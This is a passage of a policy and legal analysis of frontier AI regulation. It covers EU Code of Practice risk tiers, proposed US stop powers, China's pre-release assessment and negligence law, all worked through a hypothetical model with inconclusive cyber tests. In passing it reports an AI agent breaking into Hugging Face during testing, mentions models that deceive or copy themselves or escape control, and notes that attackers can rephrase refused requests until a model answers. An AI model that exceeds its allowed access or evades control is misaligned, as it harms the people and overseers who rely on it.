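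These reports describe questions and warnings, but no evaluation, restriction or fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt a company more than a fine.

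Companies that build products on another company's model can also complain to the AI Office about the model's developer under Article 89, and people who work for a developer can report violations anonymously through the office's secure inbox. For example, one of Model A's testers could report that executives had ignored the inconclusive results, without waiting for the Commission to ask.

### Can developers set the bar wherever they like?

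The obvious criticism of the Code is that it lets companies judge their own work. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) puts "acceptable" in quotation marks when it describes what signatories must assess before deployment. The caution is justified, because the Code defines acceptance criteria as those a signatory's own framework uses to decide whether risks are acceptable. It sets no probability of disaster, number of deaths or amount of damage in euros above which release is forbidden.

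A developer's freedom to define risk tiers has limits, though. Suppose Model A's developer defined a single cyber tier, which a model would reach only by shutting down a national power grid with no human help. This tier is measurable, and Model A has not reached it, so the developer would meet two of the Code's formal requirements. But the developer would also have to justify how the tier ensures that the overall cyber risk is acceptable. It could hardly do so, because the Code's description of that risk includes making attacks easier for human hackers, which the tier does not cover.

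The Code also requires the tiers to be "appropriate" and the framework to be state-of-the-art. Signatories must read the Code's provisions in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, which makes it harder to rely on a loophole. A developer also cannot leave the cyber risk off its list, as it might with a less obvious danger.

The limits are weaker in a close case. One developer might accept a 1 percent annual chance that its model will help someone cut off a city's water, while another might accept only 0.01 percent. Both could define sensible risk tiers, commission outside tests and write careful justifications. The Code gives no figure that the AI Office could use to show that the first developer is wrong, so the office would have to argue that a 1 percent risk is too high to count as adequately mitigated under Article 55.

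A company can also move its line. There must always be a tier that the model has not reached, so a company whose model passes the highest tier must add another above it. This helps with planning, but it means no tier is a permanent barrier. The company must record the change and its reasons in a changelog and give the AI Office the updated framework within five business days of approving it. The Code does not say clearly whether an update must be approved two weeks before a release, as the original framework must.

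The timing of the first framework gives the office some warning. If a company approves that framework two weeks before release, the office will have it about a week before the model reaches the market. The office can then question a suspicious tier early, though it may not have seen the test results or the company's decision on that model.

The criticism is therefore right that developers choose the level of risk, but it overstates how freely they choose. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires a developer to justify its thresholds to the Commission, which can test the model and seek its withdrawal. How much that difference matters will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject a justification, which it has not yet done publicly.

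### Model A in Europe

Assume that Model A's developer has signed the Code and treats the model as having reached the second cyber tier. It plans to offer the model through its own servers, limit the security features to customers it has checked, and monitor accounts for attacks on industrial systems. Outside evaluators spend several weeks trying to get around these measures and seldom succeed. The developer could reasonably find the remaining risk acceptable and release the model on those terms, if the model's other systemic risks were also acceptable. It would explain in its report why the inconclusive capability tests did not change that decision.

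Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify. The Code requires safeguards that take the method of release into account and withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. Model A's refusals and monitoring would not meet that standard once the weights were public. Unless new tests showed that the model could not help hackers reach the pumps, the developer should find the risk of that release unacceptable. Having signed the Code, it should then keep the weights private.

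The developer could still publish the weights without an official's prior approval. If it did, the AI Office could request the test records, evaluate the model and ask the developer to withdraw it, and the Commission could fine the developer, but neither could recall copies that had already been downloaded.

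## When can a government block a release?

A government can block a release in three ways. It can require an official's approval before every release, as a licensing system does. It can let an official stop a particular model while others go ahead. Or it can require the official to ask a judge for an order. When nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, licensing keeps it off the market until an official approves it. Under the other two systems, the developer can release the model unless an official acts to stop it, and under the third the official must also persuade a judge.

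As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law giving the federal government any of these powers specifically over frontier models. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked companies to submit such models for a government review of their cyber capabilities 30 days before full release, but taking part is voluntary, according to *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026).

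Four proposals would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who had not published any text by mid-September. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went to committee on September 29, 2025, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Anthropic circulated the fourth proposal, a private draft, in October 2026.

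| Proposal and status | Trigger | Who decides | Proof required | Appeal | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, as introduced) | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by listed routes | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal courts in Washington | Bars state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
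| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft (unpublished) | The government judges a model unsafe | The federal government; extent of the power under discussion | No standard reported | Federal court | Would override state AI laws |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938 (bill) | Failure to take part in a federal testing program | Department of Energy runs the program | No pass mark for the model | Apparently no special procedure | Apparently no override |
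| Anthropic's draft (privately circulated) | Imminent risk of the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk; no burden of proof reported | Ordinarily the federal appeals court in Washington | Would override some laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

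### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act would not require approval before release.

The bill takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, but adds cases where a model helps someone develop or release a "cyber weapon" in ways that are not publicly available. This addition could cover the danger that worried Model A's testers, because it doesn't require the model to act without human oversight. If Model A helped a criminal group build tools for an attack on a power grid that caused $2 billion in damage, the attack might count. An attack on a water utility that caused $700 million in damage still would not, unless it killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The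 bill does not define "cyber weapon", so a company could argue that the term doesn't cover advice on breaking into a network.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a risk that harm will happen. Read literally, the definition can be met even when the harm is not close. A government lawyer could argue that Model A presents an imminent catastrophic risk from the day its developer publishes the weights, even if nobody is planning an attack. The company would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless.

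The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the risk was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding, with facts and reasons. If the Secretary had already published relevant test methods, the finding would also have to include an assessment using those methods.

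Suppose the bill were law and the Secretary served a provisional order on Model A's developer on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing at the Commerce Department. If it requested one on that day, the Secretary would have to decide by April 10, and the provisional order would lapse on April 15 unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but only with a new finding each time.

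At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. The bill doesn't define this phrase either. In federal procurement rules, it means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a lower standard than "more likely than not". If the courts adopted that meaning, Model A's inconclusive tests probably wouldn't be enough on their own. They might be enough if, for example, investigators had also found hackers using the model to map a utility's control systems.

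Until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The developer could therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge considered the evidence. It could then challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set it aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The judge would review the Secretary's reasoning, not decide afresh whether Model A was dangerous. The order would stay in force during the challenge unless the court suspended it. Violations would carry civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

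The bill also lets the Secretary issue an order narrower than a full ban, by restricting particular channels of access or making a restriction depend on whether specified safeguards are in place. For example, the Secretary could forbid the publication of Model A's weights but still let customers use the model through monitored servers. On the available evidence, that order would be much easier to defend than a complete suspension.

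### Who would warn the Secretary?

The bill relies partly on independent verification organizations, private evaluators that the Commerce Department would license. If one determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk that its developer had not acceptably mitigated, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

Only a "very large" developer would have to hire such an organization. A developer is "very large" if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. If Model A's developer had taken in $2 billion and spent $3 billion, it would need a framework, a yearly compliance audit and a disclosure statement, but no continuing assessment by a licensed evaluator. The Secretary might then learn about the inconclusive tests only from the transparency report, which the developer could publish on the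 day of release.

Even a licensed evaluator could not block a release. If it made recommendations, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done, or intended to do, about them. The evaluator would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Under this test, a model that helped cure diseases could carry more risk than one that wrote advertisements. The bill's emergency power has no such test, so large benefits would not prevent the Secretary from finding an imminent risk.

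Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves the first decision on release to companies with "a strong incentive to release risky AI systems", though it acknowledges that the bill provides a way to halt deployment afterwards. The objection is sound, because the evaluators would only add a second opinion, and only for the largest companies.

The bill would also require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which could stop a release. The US attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, could ask a court for an injunction to enforce that duty. If Model A's framework forbade publishing the weights until testers could rule out unaided attacks, a court could order the developer to keep them private. The attorney general would have to prove a breach of the framework, which is much easier than proving an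 imminent catastrophe. The bill would also direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company might not be free to promise as little as it can under SB 53.

### The Senate proposals and a shutdown bill

The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft would impose a duty of care on companies and let the government block releases. Stan reports that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer might meet that duty and still face a blocking order, because a model can be dangerous even when its developer has been careful.

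The senators had not settled how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz wrote that the talks concerned catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text covered only those threats, it would not cover Model A's help with cyberattacks. The draft's reported focus on "known" risks could also exclude Model A, since nobody knows whether it has the dangerous capability.

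The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is closer to licensing. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Energy would have to set up a program to test advanced systems for dangerous behavior. Companies would have to take part or face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter. The bill makes participation a condition of release but does not require the model to pass. Model A's developer could apparently cooperate with the testers, receive another inconclusive result and still release the model.

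According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), proposed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

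That bill would be of little use before a release. It covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and an unreleased Model A has earned nothing. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not have covered that breach, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

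### Anthropic's draft

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating a draft bill after Politico revealed it. Under the draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

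To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would need an order from a judge of the federal district court in Washington. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Anthropic has proposed an AI safety bill that would regulate Anthropic itself. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft follows a policy framework the company published in June. The framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* called the policies "sensible" and said they would let the government "block or deter dangerous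 deployments".

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold and in having a judge check the government's power over its models. But the draft includes burdens that a self-interested company might have left out, such as compulsory testing, public reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This doesn't settle whether the threshold is too high, because the power to block a release is meant to prevent the first such disaster.

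Having to go to court would make a large difference for Model A. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order and defend it later. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a judge first, and it would probably fail if it had only inconclusive test results. It might do better if the developer were about to publish the weights, since a judge could not undo that later. Going to court would not necessarily mean months of delay, because courts can issue temporary orders quickly in an emergency.

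### The June 2026 suspension

The federal government has already interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models without a law designed for that purpose. Anthropic said US export restrictions halted access on June 12, 2026. According to The News International, the restrictions ended on June 30 and access returned on July 1.

Export controls limit the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. A company that can't reliably tell foreign users from American ones may have to switch a service off for everyone. The government can impose these controls without showing an imminent risk of 50 deaths, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency action.

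In a commentary on the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, the Institute for Law & AI criticized the use of legal powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the affected company, and called for legislation as soon as possible. This criticism applies well to export controls. A dedicated stop power would at least require the government to state a reason, set a time limit and allow a court challenge.

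The FRONTIER Act might not prevent another suspension like the one in June. It would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who restricted Model A's export because a foreign intelligence service might use it could say they were acting on a different ground. Anthropic's draft reportedly goes further and bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. That would protect Anthropic from another such suspension, but it would also stop officials from using an older power in an unforeseen emergency that the new law does not cover.

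### What would happen to state laws?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt (displace) some state laws on AI. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this preemption.

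The text may not do everything its sponsors intended. A company could argue that "enforce" covers existing state laws, while a state could answer that duties enacted in 2025 are not "new". SB 53's requirement that a company follow its own framework is also hard to classify as disclosure, an outside audit or incident reporting, so California might be able to keep enforcing it.

The gap is larger for release bans. A ban like the one in the vetoed SB 1047 doesn't fall neatly into any of the three areas. The federal bill could therefore override the mild disclosure laws that states have passed while leaving states free to pass the much stricter bans they abandoned. A court might avoid that odd result by holding that a state ban conflicts with the federal scheme as a whole, but the bill does not expressly provide for that.

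Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) defends a uniform national standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Duplicate rules would add some work for Model A's developer, which would file separate disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, but those laws are so similar that most of the work for one would serve for the others. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made a stronger argument against the June 2026 draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports his view that the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and prevent states from addressing new harms. That draft would have limited preemption to three years, but his group complains that the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date.

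By late November, Trahan had moved closer to the critics' position. Broadband Breakfast reports that her November 19 outline would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones, though no bill text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Under her new version, Model A's developer would have to meet both the federal rule and any stricter state rule.

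Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in November, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) expects AI legislation to be difficult to enact, since Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds interest in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

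### China's security assessment and filing

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Article 17 of its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 15, 2023, applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize society, which normally includes public chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities. The rules do not cover a model that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public in mainland China.

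The procedure is called a filing but works much like an approval. The provider tests its model and sends the results and supporting documents to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can test the model themselves before the national office completes the filing. A company that builds a service on an already filed model generally goes through a simpler registration.

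A technical document published in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, gave providers numerical criteria for the assessment:

- In a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, at least 96 percent had to be acceptable.
- In a test with at least 1,000 questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers had to be acceptable.
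- The model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer.
- It could refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions that it should answer.

The last criterion prevents a provider from passing by making the model refuse every sensitive question. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

The 2024 document listed 31 risks in five groups: content that violated "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialized fields such as medicine. The first group included threats to national security and the promotion of terrorism, so the assessment covered more than political speech. The document also told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and models that might deceive people or copy themselves, but it set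 no numerical test for those dangers.

Model A might do well under these criteria and still help someone attack a power grid. It would pass comfortably if it refused 97 percent of forbidden questions, but an attacker could keep rephrasing a request until the model answered. A small failure rate may be tolerable for offensive remarks, which each do limited harm, but it is much less reassuring when one useful answer could cause a blackout. China's system therefore shows that a government can run pre-release checks on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that such checks can detect catastrophic risks.

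### Should governments license frontier models?

The main argument for licensing is that someone with no financial interest in the release should decide on it before any harm is possible. The developer of Model A has spent $280 million on compute and earns nothing from the model until release. Under a stop power, officials may first see the test results on launch day, when customers can already use the model. If the developer has published the weights, an order to withdraw them will come too late.

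Delay is the most obvious drawback of licensing. Many models will be harmless, but patients, scientists and businesses can't use them while an office works through its queue. Competitors in other countries may not wait. Supporters of licensing can answer that the law could set a deadline, perhaps the 30 days in Trump's voluntary scheme, after which a developer could release its model unless the office objected. This is a reasonable compromise, but it turns the license into a stop power with a waiting period. An overworked office would let Model A through without making a decision.

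Officials may also lack the expertise to decide. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight is becoming harder as models become more powerful. A government can hire outside specialists, as with the FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators, but expertise wouldn't settle Model A's case, because the test was inconclusive and even the company's own testers don't know whether the model is safe. The outcome would depend on the burden of proof. The office would refuse the license if the developer had to show that Model A was safe, and grant it if the office had to show that the model was dangerous.

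Critics also worry about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Large companies can afford long applications and may welcome a process that keeps out smaller rivals. The regulator may also depend on the industry's experts, as the US Federal Aviation Administration did when it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

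High thresholds would spare most small companies, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would help. The FRONTIER Act would also require a yearly report on whether evaluators were independent of the industry. But a stop power is open to capture too, since an official who is too friendly with a company can choose not to use it. The act would give this power to the Commerce Department. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 House Democrats were investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the commerce secretary's family had influenced his decisions in a case of suspected chip smuggling. The department said it had followed proper procedure.

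The remaining objection is that requiring a license to publish Model A's weights could violate the developer's First Amendment right to free speech. American courts are suspicious of laws that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to go to court promptly and bear the burden of proving that a film was unprotected. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

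The government could reply that it was regulating what Model A can do to a power grid, and that nobody reads billions of weights to learn the developer's opinions. That is a good argument for restricting a paid service that carries out tasks for customers, but a less certain one for restricting published weights and research. No general ruling settles how far the First Amendment protects model weights. A system that requires the agency to go to court, as Anthropic's draft does, would be easier to defend than an ordinary license because it follows the procedure in *Freedman* more closely.

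The case for licensing is much stronger for publishing a model's weights than for offering access through a company's own servers. If a model runs on monitored servers and the first signs of misuse appear in week three, an official with the power to stop it can still have it switched off. Licensing only the publication of weights would cover the one decision that a later order can't reverse, and would cause less delay than licensing every release, but it would also face the most serious free-speech challenge.

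## What makes a safeguard reasonable?

The April 8, 2024 version of SB 1047 required "reasonable safeguards" before a developer released a model that had no positive safety determination. It defined 21 terms, but not "reasonable safeguards". A court would probably have turned to negligence law, under which judges and juries have been deciding what is reasonable for centuries. Courts generally assume that a legislature that uses an established legal term intends its established meaning.

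The governor vetoed SB 1047, but what counts as a reasonable safeguard still matters because injured people can sue a developer for negligence without any AI statute. According to an article in the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes a general duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so frontier developers already face considerable potential liability. For the same reason, Brookings thought the bill would mostly clarify an existing duty.

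### What a negligence claim involves

Suppose a criminal group uses Model A to help shut down a regional power grid, and the resulting surge ruins a hospital's equipment. If the hospital sued the developer for negligence, it would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

The developer would probably deny that it had a duty to protect strangers from criminals. OpenAI made a similar argument in a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Model A's developer would find that argument harder to make, because its testers had reported that they could not rule out this kind of attack. It could foresee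 that some customers would be criminals, even if it might not have foreseen that these particular customers were.

To show a breach, the hospital would have to prove that the developer did less than a reasonable company would have done, given what the developer knew or should have known before the attack. The blackout alone would not prove this, since careful companies have accidents too.

Causation could be the hardest part to prove. The hospital would need to show that the missing safeguard would probably have stopped the attack. The claim might fail if the criminals could easily have got the same help from a rival's model. The developer could also argue that the crime relieved it of responsibility, though courts often reject that argument when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

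Negligence law mainly protects people from physical injury and property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses recover purely economic losses from a gas leak near Los Angeles. If an AI model contributed to a blackout, shops that lost only a week's trade might therefore get nothing. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes extending the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong.

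An attorney general seeking an injunction under the final SB 1047 would not have had to prove that anyone had already been harmed. The court would mainly have needed negligence law's rules on breach.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose from a New York pier, hit a tanker's propeller and sank with a cargo of flour. The employee in charge had left the barge 21 hours before it broke loose. If he had been on board, he could have reported the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

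In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Hand held that the owner in this case should have had someone on board during working hours.

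Suppose Model A's developer could hire a team to review suspicious accounts around the clock for $20 million. The team would reduce the chance that someone uses the model to cause $500 million in damage from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected loss would then fall from $25 million to $2.5 million. That $22.5 million reduction is more than the team costs, so the developer would be negligent if it didn't hire the team.

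If the team cut the chance by only 3 points, to 2 percent, it would prevent $15 million in expected loss, and the developer could reasonably decide not to hire it. The answer changes when the reduction reaches 4 points, which would prevent $20 million (4 percent of $500 million).

The answer also depends on the developer's other safeguards. Suppose it could spend $2 million on identity checks that would cut the chance from 5 percent to 2 percent. Omitting them would plainly be negligent. But once they were in place, even a perfect review team could prevent at most another $10 million in expected loss, so the developer would not have to spend $20 million to hire it.

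This calculation differs from a literal reading of Hand's formula, which compares the burden with the whole expected loss, not just the part the precaution would prevent. On that reading, the less effective team would still be compulsory, because $20 million is less than $25 million. Economists use the reduction in expected loss. This makes more sense, because a safeguard that does nothing should not become compulsory just because the danger is large. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand applied differed somewhat from the one modern scholars use in his name.

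The burden of a safeguard includes the benefits other people lose because of it, as well as what the developer spends. If the review team kept locking out engineers who were using Model A to repair a utility's software, the utility would lose that help and might be less secure. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to other kinds of liability partly because it takes better account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to people outside the company.

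A developer that writes down such a calculation also takes a risk, because jurors may dislike seeing a price put on people's lives. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages over the fuel system of the Ford Pinto, citing evidence that Ford had balanced lives against profits and delayed cheap repairs. The Hand formula would not have excused Ford if the repairs were as cheap as the court believed. But the case may still make a company's lawyers nervous about recording how it weighed a $20 million safeguard against a city's power supply.

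### When nobody knows the probability

The 5 percent in the example is invented, and Model A's developer could not reliably estimate the real figure. Barge owners had seen many barges break loose, but no frontier model is known to have caused damage on the scale that SB 1047 covered, so developers have no accident rate to consult. Model A's own tests were also inconclusive.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $500 million attack at 0.1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. They agree that the review team would stop nine attacks in ten. The team would prevent $450,000 in expected loss by the first expert's estimate and $45 million by the second's. If the team costs $20 million, it is far too expensive by the first estimate and clearly worth the money by the second, and a court would have little basis for choosing between the experts.

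The size of the harm is uncertain too. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $50 billion blackout would add $50 million to the expected loss, twice as much as the 5 percent risk in the original example. The result could therefore depend on a disaster so unlikely that the testers never discussed it. The developer might also be unable to pay for such a disaster, in which case the threat of a lawsuit would give the developer too little reason to prevent it.

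The formula can still settle some disputes, so not knowing the probability of an attack is a poor excuse for omitting a cheap safeguard that works. If the review team stops nine attacks in ten, it is worth $20 million only if the chance of an attack is above about 4.4 percent, and the experts disagree about whether it is. An equally effective safeguard that cost $200,000 would be worth having at any chance above about 0.04 percent, and both experts put the chance higher than that.

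Courts also do not require juries to do this arithmetic. A jury usually hears witnesses and decides what a reasonably careful company would have done. Hand offered the algebra only as a possible way to clarify his idea. The informal approach avoids false precision, but jurors still have to judge how likely the attack was after it has happened, when it is easy to think the developer should have seen it coming.

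### Comparing the legal wordings

Lawmakers and the drafters of the EU's voluntary code have used at least five different expressions for how safe is safe enough.

| Wording | Text and status | What the developer has to show | Model A, with inconclusive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably exclude" | SB 1047, version of April 8, 2024 (bill, later amended) | The model has no hazardous capability and does not come close to one | Fails |
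| "Reasonable assurance" | SB 1047, version of June 5, 2024 (bill, later amended) | There are good grounds for confidence that the model has no hazardous capability | Fails |
| "Reasonable care" | SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | The developer acted as a careful company would | Could pass, depending on the developer's precautions |
| "Appropriate safeguards" | SB 1047, final text (vetoed); RAISE Act, text of June 2025 (signed, later replaced) | The safeguards suit the risk | Could pass on monitored servers; would struggle if the developer published the weights |
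| "Acceptable" risk | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The remaining risk meets criteria that the developer has set and justified | Depends on the criteria and the safeguards |

"Reasonably exclude" is the strictest of these, and "reasonable assurance" is probably next. Brookings thought "reasonable assurance" required more care and confidence than "reasonable care", which had the advantage of hundreds of years of precedent. It expected the change to reasonable care to bring less rigor and more legal certainty. The other terms are harder to rank because some describe the developer's conduct and others describe the remaining risk. "Acceptable" could be the toughest standard in the table or the weakest, depending on where the company sets its limit.

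Nuclear law offers the best guide to "reasonable assurance". Before a US reactor can operate, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find reasonable assurance that the reactor will not endanger public health and safety. In *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. NRC* (1976), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that this standard required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The Commission has also refused to equate the phrase with 95 percent confidence or any other fixed figure, and uses technical judgement in each case instead. These rulings weaken the claim that the June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to prove that their models were safe.

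But the phrase would have meant less in SB 1047 than it does in nuclear law. A reactor's owner must satisfy detailed engineering rules, and a regulator reviews the evidence before the reactor starts operating. Model A's developer would have written its own tests and decided for itself whether the results were sufficient.

The Supreme Court also let regulators accept less certainty at an early stage. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), it upheld a permit to build an experimental reactor near Detroit even though some safety questions remained open, because the owner would need a firmer safety finding before operating it. Training a model under safeguards and testing it before release follows the same logic. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor without fuel cannot melt down, while a thief could steal a model before its developer finishes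 testing it.

Unlike the Hand formula, nuclear law requires a minimum level of safety regardless of cost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), an appeals court held that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could not consider cost when deciding what "adequate protection" of the public required, though it could when considering extra safety beyond that level. A court might have read SB 1047's ban on "unreasonable risk" as a similar minimum. It would more likely have weighed costs and benefits, because "unreasonable" is a negligence term and the bill did not say that cost was irrelevant.

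Data-security law is a closer comparison in one respect, because it also deals with intruders who keep changing their methods. After hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of unfair practices. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), an appeals court described the legal test as a cost-benefit analysis of factors including the probability and size of the harm and the cost of better security. It held that the company had fair notice that its security might fail that test, even though the FTC had issued no detailed rules. Under this approach, Model A's developer would find it harder to defend its safeguards after a second attack than after the first.

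The EU's data-protection regulation requires "appropriate" security measures, taking into account the state of the art, the cost and the risk. After hackers stole data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the theft did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove they were appropriate. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would be sensible for frontier models too, because the developer has the test results and a hospital suing the developer does not. In an ordinary American negligence case, the hospital would have to prove that the developer was careless.

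### The four factors in the final SB 1047

The California Legislature gave courts some help in section 22606(b) of the enrolled bill. In deciding whether a developer had exercised reasonable care, a court would have considered:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
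- the quality and rigor with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could have done well on all of them and still lost. The list did not mention the cost of a safeguard or the benefits of the model, but it did not exclude them, so a court could still have used the Hand formula.

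Suppose Model A's developer promised in its protocol that staff would review every suspicious account within an hour, but its records showed that they usually took two days. A court could have praised the protocol and still found the developer careless for not following it. If the developer had instead promised a review within two days and kept that promise, a court would have weighed its compliance in its favor and the protocol's poor quality against it. California's SB 53, which is in force, has no equivalent test of quality.

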